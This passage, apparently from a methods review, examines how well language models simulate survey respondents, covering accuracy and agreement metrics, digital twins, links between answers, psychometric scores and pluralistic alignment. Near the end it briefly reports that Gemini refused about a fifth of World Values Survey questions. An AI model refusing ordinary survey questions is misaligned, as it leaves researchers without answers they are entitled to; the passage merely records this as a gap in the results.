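Kappa was clearly below the benchmark's in four of the six combinations of model and question, and the MAE was clearly worse in five. Claude's results on vaccine safety show why one measure isn't enough. Its kappa was statistically indistinguishable from the benchmark's, but its MAE was 0.97, compared with 0.70. Claude predicted that 34% of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did. These widely spread predictions increased $D$, which kept kappa high despite the large errors.

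Predicting "agree" for everyone, the simplest possible guess, would give an MAE of 0.71 based on the published shares. That is much better than Claude's MAE and almost as good as the regression's. The guess would have a kappa of zero, because it doesn't distinguish more sceptical respondents from less sceptical ones. An evaluator who looked only at the MAE would therefore miss nearly everything the regression captured about individuals.

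All three models almost never predicted a neutral answer on vaccine safety. In the real data, 26% of people chose "neither agree nor disagree", compared with 5% of Claude's predictions, 1% of Gemini's and none of GPT-5.4-mini's. On the federal oversight question, the models put between 56% and 86% of people in the middle category, where the real share was 38%, so they weren't avoiding the middle of the scale in general. That category, "only some confidence", is a definite opinion. Huang and Lee suggest that many people choose "neither" because they have no view, and that the models infer one from each profile anyway. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the survey didn't ask people why they were neutral.

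### A prompt that improved one match and worsened another

Huang and Lee then varied whether party came first, in the middle or last in the profile, and whether the prompt was written as casual sentences addressed to "you" or as a formal survey record with labelled fields. Putting party first in the formal version raised kappa on federal oversight by 0.18 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.13 for Claude and 0.07 for Gemini, although Gemini's gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Moving party to the front also reduced the MAE for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, so some of the gain in kappa was real improvement.

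On federal oversight, the formal style moved the other two models' distributions closer to the real one but moved Claude's further away. Averaged over the three positions of party, it increased Claude's Wasserstein distance by 0.036 steps, even though it raised kappa by 0.046. Claude's MSE also rose slightly, by 0.017, so its individual errors hadn't shrunk, and the gain in kappa came from changes in the spread and average of its predictions.

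Kappa rose in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, but in eight of those 23 the MSE rose too. An evaluator who chooses a prompt by its kappa should therefore also report the MAE and the variance ratio, and check the distribution separately.

### Close distributions, weak predictions

The July 2026 benchmark *When Synthetic Users Fail* found the same separation on more questions. It covers ten questions from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, the latter in 63 countries. Two Claude models and two Llama models received each person's demographic details and gave either a single answer or a probability for each option. When a model gave probabilities, the most probable option counted as its prediction for that person.

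The main baseline was a lookup table giving the most common answer among other people with the same demographics. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Survey and readout | Jensen–Shannon divergence from real shares | Individuals predicted correctly | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, single answer | 0.082 | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| General Social Survey, stated distribution | 0.017 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
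| World Values Survey, single answer | 0.274 | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| World Values Survey, stated distribution | 0.037 | 27.7% | 38.8% |

Asking for a distribution brought Sonnet much closer to the real shares but improved its individual predictions only a little. No language model beat the lookup table on either survey, and on the General Social Survey a logistic regression did better than the table, at 62.2%.

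Requiring exact matches is a strict test on the World Values Survey, where many questions have ten options, but measures that give credit for near misses didn't change the result. Sonnet's mean absolute error on that survey was 1.84 steps, compared with 1.74 for the lookup table. Anyone who already has some people's answers to a question can therefore predict the remaining answers at least as well without a language model. This comparison doesn't cover new questions, for which no answers exist yet.

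### Forecasting one person's answer from probabilities

A single predicted answer doesn't show how certain a model is, so the probabilities from decision models should have an advantage. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this in October 2026 with the fourteen models and 100 Lithuanian employees described earlier. Each employee's profile had eleven fields, including age, education, position, sector and the size of the organisation. They used the ranked probability score (RPS) to compare the probabilities for 68 questions with each employee's own answers.

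The reference forecast used the same probabilities for everyone, taken from the answer frequencies of 163 other employees in the survey. Every decision model did worse, by 6% to 55%, with a median of 20%. That is a large gap, since even simulation B in the earlier example was only 18% above the minimum.

Most of the loss came from errors in the predicted distribution for the population. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave every employee a model's average probabilities, the results were about as bad, at 7% to 51% worse than the reference. They also mixed each model's forecast with the other employees' frequencies, choosing the proportions without data from the person being predicted. The best mixtures gave the model a weight of only 5% to 25%, and none was clearly better than the frequencies alone.

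Ordinary language models did worse. Thirty-one of them each answered the questionnaire 20 times per employee, for up to 30 employees, and the repeated answers served as the forecast for that employee. These forecasts were 41% to 104% worse than the reference, mainly because the repeated answers hardly varied. For every model, pooling its answers for all the employees forecast each employee better than using only its answers for that employee.

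A regression trained on the profiles and answers of the 163 other employees did beat the reference, but only by 1.0% (confidence interval 0.1% to 1.8%).

### How much a persona can tell

The regression's small gain suggests that the profile contains little information about these answers. The RPS makes the connection exact. If $F_k(b)$ is the true share of people with persona $b$ who answer at or below point $k$, and $F_k$ is the share in the whole population, a perfect forecast based on the persona lowers the expected RPS by the fraction

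$$\frac{\sum_k\operatorname{Var}\big(F_k(b)\big)}{\sum_kF_k(1-F_k)}.$$

On average, a model that knows only a respondent's persona can explain at most the variation in answers between personas, not the variation among people who share one. Correlation has a similar limit. If a persona explains 4% of the variance in an answer, no prediction based on it can correlate with the real answers above 0.2, the square root of 0.04.

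The 1.0% figure is probably below the true limit for these employees, because 163 people is a small sample for estimating the effects of eleven fields on each question. It also applies to questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change, whereas a persona can be far more informative on a partisan subject. In Huang and Lee's sample, 70% of Democrats had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, compared with 18% of Republicans, and the ordered logit reached a kappa of 0.48 on that question.

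Models often treat a persona as more informative than it is. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Part of such a gap can arise because simulated people with the same views vary too little. In the decision model test, differences between employees accounted for 2% to 30% of the variance in a model's forecasts, compared with 1.2% for the regression. The models exaggerated these differences, but some were real, since the models ranked the employees about as well as the regression did, with average rank correlations of 0.10 to 0.19 against its 0.15.

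If the persona is the limit, better prompting won't help much. The alternative is to give the model more information about each person.

### Digital twins

Digital twins, like those in the Pew test described earlier, are built from a large amount of real data about one person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the data for such twins in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 US adults 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities, finances and demographics. Answering took each person almost two and a half hours. Each twin received most of one person's answers and predicted the rest, which came from behavioural experiments and a test of product prices.

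In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to attitudes towards hiring algorithms. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the MAE divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. The table compares four levels of information.

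| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of extra answers raised the correlation but left accuracy practically unchanged. To explain this, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both. Full twins, which also use the extra answers, might answer 3 and 5. That puts the two people in the right order, but each answer is still off by one. The correlation of 0.080 also needs careful interpretation because, although the model had no personal information in that condition, some studies showed people different versions of a question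 and the model responded to those differences.

The full twins also varied less than the real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of the model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

Other tests have found much larger benefits from personal data. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested three open models on 183 questions left out of the personas. Using all the available answers instead of 38 basic facts raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on average and correlation by 0.22. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, at 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, at 0.590.

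These correlations are about three times those of Peng and colleagues, but the questions were very different. Kinzinger and Hartmann split one questionnaire at random, so a twin often had answers on closely related subjects. Most of the test questions were about circumstances such as work, housing, income and migration, and only 4% were about attitudes, values or personality. In the Pew experiments in the previous section, models also reproduced group differences in circumstances far better than group differences in attitudes.

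The strongest evidence that richer personas help predict attitudes comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked for about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults, who also filled in questionnaires. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to 150 General Social Survey questions. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview or with one another.

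With demographics alone, the model predicted 60.4% of answers correctly, barely more than the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer. Rich personas built from both interviews and questionnaires raised this to 72.8%, about the same as the 72.6% from a conventional classifier trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. An open model trained on such answers reached 75.2% with the rich personas but only 62.2% with demographics, so the information about each person mattered more than the training. But in five economic games played for real money, the rich personas predicted people's choices no better than demographics did.

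### People's own consistency as a reference

People don't always repeat their own answers, so 100% accuracy isn't a realistic target. Toubia et al. and Park et al. therefore asked participants some of the same questions again about two weeks later. Many researchers divide a twin's accuracy by this test-retest agreement. The table also shows how much of the gap between a simple baseline's accuracy and the test-retest agreement each simulation closes.

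| Simulation | Baseline | Simulation's accuracy | Retest | Simulation ÷ retest | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, demographics | 59.3% (most common answer) | 60.4% | 79.5% | 76% | 5% |
| Park and colleagues, interview and questionnaires | 59.3% (most common answer) | 72.8% | 79.5% | 92% | 67% |
| Toubia and colleagues, full twins | 59.2% (random guess) | 71.7% | 81.7% | 88% | 56% |

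The ratio makes weak simulations look good. In Park and colleagues' study, personas built from demographics reach 76% of human consistency but are barely more accurate than always predicting the most common answer. In Toubia and colleagues' study, random guessing would score 72% of the retest figure. That study's 56% would probably fall with a stronger baseline, since in the later studies a model with no personal information was far more accurate than chance.

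Test-retest agreement isn't a strict ceiling either, although researchers often call it one. As in the earlier yes-or-no example, someone who answers yes at random 70% of the time repeats an answer only 58% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes is right 70% of the time. Memory can also inflate retest agreement, because people may repeat an answer they remember. An evaluator should therefore report the baseline, the simulation's score and the retest score separately, not just a ratio.

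## How answers to different questions go together

Suppose half of a population answers yes to each of two questions, and a simulation reproduces both percentages exactly. The share of people who say yes to both could still be anything from 0 to 50%.

| Share of people (%) | No overlap | Unrelated answers | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Yes to the first only | 50 | 25 | 0 |
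| Yes to the second only | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| No to both | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Correlation | −1 | 0 | 1 |

All three columns give the same result on each question, so scoring one question at a time can't distinguish them. If shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of respondents answer yes to two questions, the share answering yes to both can be anywhere from $\max(0,p_1+p_2-1)$ to $\min(p_1,p_2)$. These limits, called the Fréchet bounds, are often too wide to be useful. Wu and Xiao give an example from a 2019 Pew survey in which 52.1% of people had credit-card debt and 40.6% had a car loan, so the share with both could be anywhere from 0 to 40.6%. The actual share was 28.0%, compared with 16.1% in a population simulated with the decision model Jev.

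Anyone counting people with two traits, such as households with both kinds of debt, needs to know the overlap. Market segmentation also depends on it, because it groups people by their combinations of answers. In a regression of one answer on the other, the slope would be −1, 0 or 1, depending on the column. Psychological scales depend on the overlap too, because they add up several answers. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, everybody in the first column scores 1, while in the last column half the people score 0 and half score 2.

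### Measuring the links

For two yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the odds ratio,

$$OR=\frac{p_{yy}\,p_{nn}}{p_{yn}\,p_{ny}},$$

where $p_{yn}$ is the share who answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and so on. A value of 1 means that the answers are unrelated. For the two debts it was 3.28 in the survey and 1.69 in the simulation, so Jev made the link too weak. But Jev also gave too few people each debt (43.7% and 30.6%). With those shares and the real odds ratio, the overlap would still be only about 19.5%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from errors on the single questions, which the overlap alone wouldn't reveal.

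Jev understated some links between answers and exaggerated others. In the survey, people who expected race relations to improve by 2050 were much more likely to expect better public education as well, with an odds ratio of 7.50, but the simulation's odds ratio was only 2.58. People with traditional values were less likely to think that men and women are good at similar things at work. Jev greatly exaggerated this negative link, with an odds ratio of 0.046 compared with 0.48 in the survey.

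With more questions, an evaluator can compute the correlation for every pair and compare the real and simulated tables of correlations. The Frobenius distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the tables, and it grows with the number of questions. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs before taking the root gives a typical error per pair. Some researchers instead correlate the two sets of correlations with each other, but this can miss simulated correlations that are all too strong or too weak. If three real correlations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the simulated ones are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, this measure equals 1, although the typical error is 0.31.

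Cronbach's alpha summarises how consistently people answer the $J$ questions of one scale:

$$\alpha=\frac{J}{J-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j\operatorname{Var}(Y_j)}{\operatorname{Var}\big(\sum_jY_j\big)}\right).$$

For five equally variable questions, alpha is 0.68 if every pair correlates at 0.3 and 0.88 if every pair correlates at 0.6. Psychologists call alpha a measure of reliability, although it measures agreement between questions, not whether people repeat their answers later. Scale designers usually want a high alpha, but a simulation's alpha should match the human value. If it is higher, the simulated people are too consistent.

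Factor analysis is used to find a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between answers, and it gives each question a loading for how strongly it reflects each trait. Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the real and simulated lists of loadings, so 1 means the same pattern. However, the analyst has to decide which simulated factor corresponds to which real one, and choosing the best pairing raises the coefficient by chance. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the average coefficient was 0.86 for a questionnaire on work engagement and 0.83 for one on work performance. Shuffling the question labels still gave 0.76 for engagement but only 0.37 for performance, so the 0.83 for performance is much stronger evidence of a real match than the 0.86 for engagement. On engagement, ten of the 37 models did no better than chance.

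The energy distance between whole lists of answers covers every question at once but, as shown earlier, reacts only weakly to a lost correlation.

All of these measures need a noise floor, which is the difference expected from sampling error alone. A correlation near zero has a typical error of about 0.1 when it comes from 100 people, so even two random samples of that size from the same population would typically differ by about 0.14 on the correlation between any two questions.

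### Where simulated links come from

Many simulations ask the model each question separately. The persona is then the only thing that connects one simulated person's answers. For two answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ and a persona $b$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2\mid b)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_1\mid b],\,\mathbb{E}[Y_2\mid b]\big).$$

The first term is the link between answers among people who share a persona, and drawing each answer separately sets it to zero. If the persona predicts little about the answers, the simulated links will be too weak. They can still be too strong if one fact, such as party, determines nearly all of the model's answers.

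Huang, Li and Shao tested two models on questions about personal values from the European Social Survey, in countries left out of training. The first, fine-tuned on single questions, had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.014 from the real answers, but its values of Cronbach's alpha were off by 0.49 on average. The second answered the questions in sequence and saw its own earlier answers, which reduced the error in alpha to 0.09 but raised the divergence to 0.045.

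The proposed method combines the two approaches. One model learns the response distribution for each question, and another learns from complete questionnaires and generates sixteen candidate questionnaires per person. The method then reweights whole questionnaires, without changing any individual answer, until the share giving each answer matches the first model's prediction. The divergence stayed at 0.014 and the error in alpha fell to 0.03. The method requires data in which each real respondent answered several questions, but not necessarily many respondents. In a harder test with new questions, training on 1,000 respondents left an error in alpha of 0.07, compared with 0.41 for the single-question model.

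### Two tests on the World Values Survey

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (January 2026) presents a framework that measures both single-question distributions and correlations. It compared two ways of making the small model Phi-3 answer as ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was an ordinary persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of one group. Each version answered 193 questions 500 times.

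OpinionGPT came closer to the real response distributions for eight of the ten groups. The personas better matched the pattern of correlations between questions, but neither method did well. The personas' correlations matched the human ones with a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. OpinionGPT's typical error per pair of questions was slightly smaller, at 0.64 against 0.68. So for individual questions, the personas reproduce the structure better only if the size of the correlations is ignored. When the researchers combined the questions into twelve topics, the personas did better on both measures.

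These correlations also describe groups rather than individuals, because the researchers averaged each group's answers before correlating the questions across the ten groups. If conservatives pray more than liberals and also prefer lower taxes, the two answers will be correlated across groups even if they are unrelated among individual conservatives. The model answered each question separately, so it produced no linked answers that could be used to test correlations among individuals. An estimate of how many people have both of two traits would need a different check.

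Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, had four small models each answer 143 questions in a single conversation, and counted each repeat of the conversation as one respondent. The study introduced the self-correlation distance, which is the Frobenius distance between two matrices of correlations between answers to different questions, one computed across conversations and the other across real people.

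The self-correlation distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people. The set-up with the best average answers, in which Mistral 7B wrote out its reasoning first, was also one of the more rigid. Its mean squared difference from US averages was 0.022, similar to the differences among Western countries, but its self-correlation distance was 1.62. Llama 3 had a worse squared difference of 0.059 and a better self-correlation distance of 1.29.

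Libovický also found that two common single-question measures, the mean squared difference from the human average and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, only partly agree. Over all set-ups, their correlation was 0.47 and their rank correlation was 0.72, so they often put set-ups in a similar order. The correlation was 0.83 for Mistral but only 0.28 for Llama 3. Some disagreement is expected, because the first measure uses only the human average and the second uses the whole distribution.

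There are two reasons for caution about the self-correlation results. None of the conversations had a persona, so the differences between them come from random sampling of one model, while the human correlations come from differences between people. The published distances also can't be plain Frobenius distances over 143 questions, because sampling noise in the human data alone would produce larger values. They must have been rescaled somehow, so they are comparable only within the study.

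### A psychometric audit and its score

*Plausible but Not Valid* tested 37 models on the Lithuanian employee survey described earlier. Each model simulated the same 100 employees, usually answering all 68 items in one call, and the researchers compared its answers with those of all 263 people in the survey. The Psychometric Similarity Score (PSS) combines five components, each between 0 and 1:

$$PSS=0.25D+0.25C+0.20R+0.20M+0.10G.$$

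- $D$ is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over the items.
- $C$ is the correlation between the real and simulated correlations, over all 2,278 pairs of items.
- $R$ is 1 minus the error in Cronbach's alpha on the scale of attitudes to change.
- $M$ concerns a theory that good attitudes to change raise engagement, which in turn raises performance. Multiplying the strengths of these two links gives an indirect effect, 0.16 in the human data. $M$ is 1 minus twice the error in this effect, and never below 0.
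- $G$ is the share of 96 differences between groups that have the right direction, reduced if the simulated differences are too large or too small on average.

The main comparison was with a Gaussian copula, a statistical generator that involves no language model. It works as follows:

1. Record the share of real people who give each answer to each item.
2. Convert the answers to a bell-shaped scale and estimate their correlations.
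3. For each simulated person, draw one bell-shaped random number per item, with those correlations.
4. Turn the numbers back into answers. If 10% of people answered 1, the lowest 10% of the numbers become 1, and so on up the scale.

| Source of answers | PSS | $D$ | $C$ | $R$ | $M$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula based on all 263 people | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
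| Copula based on the other 163 people | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| MiniMax M3 (best model) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (lowest model) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Each item drawn separately | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The copula fitted to all respondents beat every model on the three components that describe the sample as a whole, $D$, $C$ and $R$. That comparison favours the copula, because the same respondents define the correct result. A fairer version, fitted only to the 163 people whom the models didn't simulate, roughly tied with the best model overall. It still has some advantage, because those 163 people are part of the reference. A copula also can't simulate a questionnaire that nobody has answered yet. Its result shows that a PSS of 0.81 isn't evidence that a model understands people, because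 copying the correlations in other respondents' answers can produce the same score.

The audit also found differences that the score doesn't capture. On average, two thirds of the pairs of subscales that should measure different things were practically indistinguishable in the simulated answers, compared with a third in the human data. A simple classifier could also tell simulated questionnaires from real ones almost perfectly. Given a real questionnaire and one simulated by MiniMax M3, it would identify the simulated one 98% of the time, but it did no better than guessing on the copula's answers.

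### Why the weights don't settle much

The researchers fixed the weights before running any models, so they could not choose them to suit the results. But the choice of weights still affects the comparison with the copula.

| Weighting | Best model | Copula based on the other 163 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Five equal weights | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Only $C$ and $R$ | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| More weight on $M$ and $G$ | 0.80 | 0.70 |

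The models' ranking barely changed with equal weights, but the ranking based on only $C$ and $R$ had a correlation of 0.50 with the original.

A component's weight also doesn't show how much it affects the ranking. $R$ and $M$ both have a weight of 0.20, but every model scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on $R$, so differences in $R$ could change the gap between two models' totals by at most 0.012. Scores on $M$ ranged from 0 to 1, so differences in $M$ could change the gap by up to 0.20.

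$M$ makes up a fifth of the score, but it is a poor basis for such large differences. The real answers of 100 employees scored only 0.71 on it, because a sample of that size measures the indirect effect imprecisely. Drawing each item separately removes the effect altogether, yet it scored almost as well, at 0.67, because an effect of zero is only 0.16 from the human value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero because it made the effect far too strong.

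In the October 2026 follow-up, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reported that a second sample of 100 real people scored below the best models, and concluded that the PSS can't rank models against real respondents at this sample size. Reporting each component separately, beside the result for a real sample of the same size, is more informative. An evaluator who needs a single number should choose the weights for a particular use. For instance, a researcher simulating data for a regression has little reason to give single-item distributions a quarter of the weight.

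### Personas with stable differences

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that simulated answers to different questions can be too strongly linked. They gave three models ordinary personas with demographic details, party and ideology, and compared the answers with three US surveys. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The models had in effect simulated a population of ideologues, whereas political scientists have long found that most people form opinions issue by issue and only the politically engaged hold a consistent set.

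Raising the temperature lowers the correlations between answers by making the answers more random. If two simulated answers correlate at 0.6 and an evaluator adds noise until half of each answer's variance is random, the correlation falls to 0.3. That may match the human value, but the same persona will now often contradict itself when asked again. Bang, Kim and Min therefore also measured retest reliability, the correlation between two answers from the same persona to the same question, and divided it by the value for people who had answered twice.

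Their latent-predisposition personas add stable differences between people instead. Each persona receives a random level of political engagement, random ratings of six basic values, and statements about particular issues, for example that its views on taxes are somewhat more conservative than those of people with similar politics. Less engaged personas depart from their party on more issues. The researchers then sharpen the answer probabilities so that repeated answers agree, and adjust them to match the real distribution for each question.

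The table gives results for 14 seven-point questions from one of the surveys, after the same adjustment to the overall response distributions. Correlation error is the Frobenius distance, counting each pair of questions once. The party-conditional energy distance compares whole lists of answers separately among Democrats and Republicans, then averages the two distances.

| Model and persona | Correlation error | Energy distance within parties | Retest reliability (human = 1) |
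|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 2.19 | 0.252 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, higher temperature | 1.59 | 0.128 | 0.39 |
| Qwen, latent predispositions | 1.85 | 0.079 | 0.96 |
| Gemma, ordinary | 3.42 | 0.424 | 1.09 |
| Gemma, latent predispositions | 2.05 | 0.071 | 1.25 |
| Two human samples | 1.10 | about −0.01 | 1.00 |

Across 91 pairs of questions, Gemma's typical error in the correlation between two answers fell from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 between two human samples. For Qwen, a higher temperature gave a lower correlation error than the new personas did, but only by making answers much less repeatable, so an evaluator who looked at correlations alone would choose the wrong method.

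Much of the improvement in energy distance came from getting each party's single-question distributions right. On the General Social Survey, the researchers also adjusted the answers to match those distributions. After this adjustment, Gemma's energy distance was already 0.019 with ordinary personas and fell only to 0.011, while its correlation error fell from 1.39 to 0.98.

The method needs real response distributions for the adjustment, and the researchers also used individual answers from half of one survey to choose its settings. When they adjusted the answers within each party, the method did worse on GPT-6.1 Sol than a simple instruction to avoid following the party line, with an error of 2.22 against 1.91. That model applied each stated difference to every question on the issue, which made answers within an issue too closely linked.

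### An order check that needs no human data

Bringing in real respondents is the only way to find out whether simulated links are right, but an evaluator can find some wrong ones without them. In November 2026, Wu and Xiao built simulated people with Jev by asking for the probability of one answer, then for the probability of the next given the first. If these probabilities describe a single population, the order can't matter, because

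$$P(b)\,P(c\mid b)=P(c)\,P(b\mid c).$$

In an invented example, a model predicts that 50% of respondents will say yes to question B. It then predicts that 60% of those who said yes to B will say yes to question C, as will 20% of the rest. When it starts with C instead, it predicts that 40% of respondents will say yes to C, and that 90% of those who did will say yes to B, as will 30% of the rest.

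| Share of simulated people (%) | Yes to both | B only | C only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| C first | 36 | 18 | 4 | 42 |

The total variation distance $D$ between the two rows is 8%. Whatever the real population looks like, at least one of the two simulations must be off by $D/2$ or more, here 4%, because if both were closer to the real distribution, the distance between them would be less than $D$. If the intended use tolerates an error of only 3%, an evaluator can already conclude that at least one of the two orders is not accurate enough.

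Wu and Xiao ran the check on two sets of three yes-or-no questions, keeping the first question fixed and swapping the other two. The swap changed the answers of 11.9% of the simulated population on race relations and 8.8% on personal finances. Jev gave slightly different probabilities when sent the same request again, but the share that changed stayed above 8.6% on race relations and 6.5% on personal finances in every combination of the three replies they collected. Wu and Xiao asked Jev to predict the same recorded survey in both orders, so any effect of question order on people's own answers can't explain the result.

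The check can show that something is wrong, but passing it is only weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. On race relations, the disagreement between the two orders implied an error of at least 6.0% in one of them, but the actual errors were 30.7% and 24.2%. A third method predicted the last two answers separately, so order couldn't affect it, and its error was still 23.1%. The two sets were hand-picked, and nobody has measured how often other models or longer scales fail.

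An evaluator can apply the same idea to an ordinary language model by having it complete the questionnaire with the questions in two different orders and comparing the combinations of answers. Sampled answers also vary between runs that use the same order, so a difference between orders counts as a failure only if it is larger than the difference between those runs.

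## Whether matched answers represent people's values

The measures so far all compare answers with answers. When the questions concern religion, abortion or family, people often draw a larger conclusion from a small distance, namely that the model represents a population's values. That could mean any of the following:

- Prediction: when someone asks the model how a population answers, it gives the right shares.
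- The model's own answers: when someone asks the question directly, without naming a population, the model gives each answer as often as the population does.
- Conduct: when the model gives advice, summarises an argument or moderates comments, the population's values shape what it does.

None of these guarantees the others. An anthropologist may predict a village's answers well without sharing any of its values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for example, describes a population in its prompt and asks the model to "Estimate the distribution of answers across that population." A low distance on that task is evidence only that the model can predict the population's answers.

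*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the framing matters. Four models answered 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 combinations of country and language. In one version, the user mentions being from the country. In another, the model is told to answer as if it were from there, and in a third, it is asked how someone from there would answer. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and the country's real answers, where 1 is the maximum.

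| Model | No country named | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Three of the four models matched the real responses most closely when prompted for a prediction, so a good score on that prompt overstates how well the same model does when answering as a persona. Gemini's prediction score also leaves out about a fifth of the questions, mostly because Gemini refused to answer them.

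The number of responses implies that each model gave one answer per question, country and prompt. A single answer has no spread, and distances to single answers favour the median, as explained in the section on scores. These results therefore show how well a model locates the typical respondent, but not whether its answers vary as a population's do.

### Should a model's answers follow the population's?

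Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave the claim about a model's own answers a name and a definition. A model $M$ is distributionally pluralistic for a population $G$ if, for a given prompt $x$, it is as likely as that population to give each response $y$:

$$P_M(y\mid x)=P_G(y\mid x).$$

Suppose 60% of a population think adults must look after their elderly parents, and 40% disagree. A distributionally pluralistic model would give the first view to 60% of users and the second to the other 40%. Sorensen and colleagues describe two alternatives. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a public finds acceptable, would present all reasonable answers to every user. A steerable model would answer from whichever perspective the user asked for.

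Simulated respondents need distributional pluralism because their answers have to vary as people's do. Sorensen and colleagues also make a broader case for it. They regard disagreement between raters as information, whereas preference training, which teaches a model to produce the replies that human raters prefer, treats it as noise around an average. They also point out that many societies value the acceptance of competing views for its own sake, and present evidence that standard alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic.

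A model that matches a population's survey answers will often repeat that population's common opinions, including harmful ones. A chatbot with users all over the world has no obvious population to match, and for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people give each answer. Some uses also need a model to behave the same way every time. Restricting the model to reasonable answers would help with the harmful opinions, but someone would have to decide which answers are reasonable, and survey results can't determine that.

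If an assistant matches a population's distribution, a user who asks it a single question about elderly parents also gets only one view, drawn at random, with no sign that many people disagree. The distribution is therefore a doubtful target for an assistant, though it is the right one for a simulator. Overton pluralism avoids this problem by including several perspectives in one response, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to do this.

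### From GlobalOpinionQA to the World Values Benchmark

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which Meister and colleagues later drew on. It contains 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers asked one Anthropic model these questions and measured the similarity of its answers to each country's as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over the questions.

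When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages. Asking how someone from a particular country would respond did bring its answers closer to those of people there.

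That movement could be crude, as one question shows. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% said it is acceptable. With no country named, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When the prompt mentioned Russia, this rose to 73.9%, while "acceptable" got 0.5%. Mentioning Russia therefore turned a 30-point underestimate of "unacceptable" into a 43-point overestimate. The model's generated explanation was that Russians tend to hold conservative views on sexuality.

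These results describe a single model from 2023, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the data set as a widely used benchmark. Durmus and colleagues warned that the surveys were not designed for language models, so their validity for this purpose is limited.

The World Values Benchmark, which Johnson (2026) presents in the thesis *Measuring the Machine*, is a later attempt that pays more attention to measurement. It works as follows:

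1. Write 6 to 20 paraphrases of a World Values Survey question.
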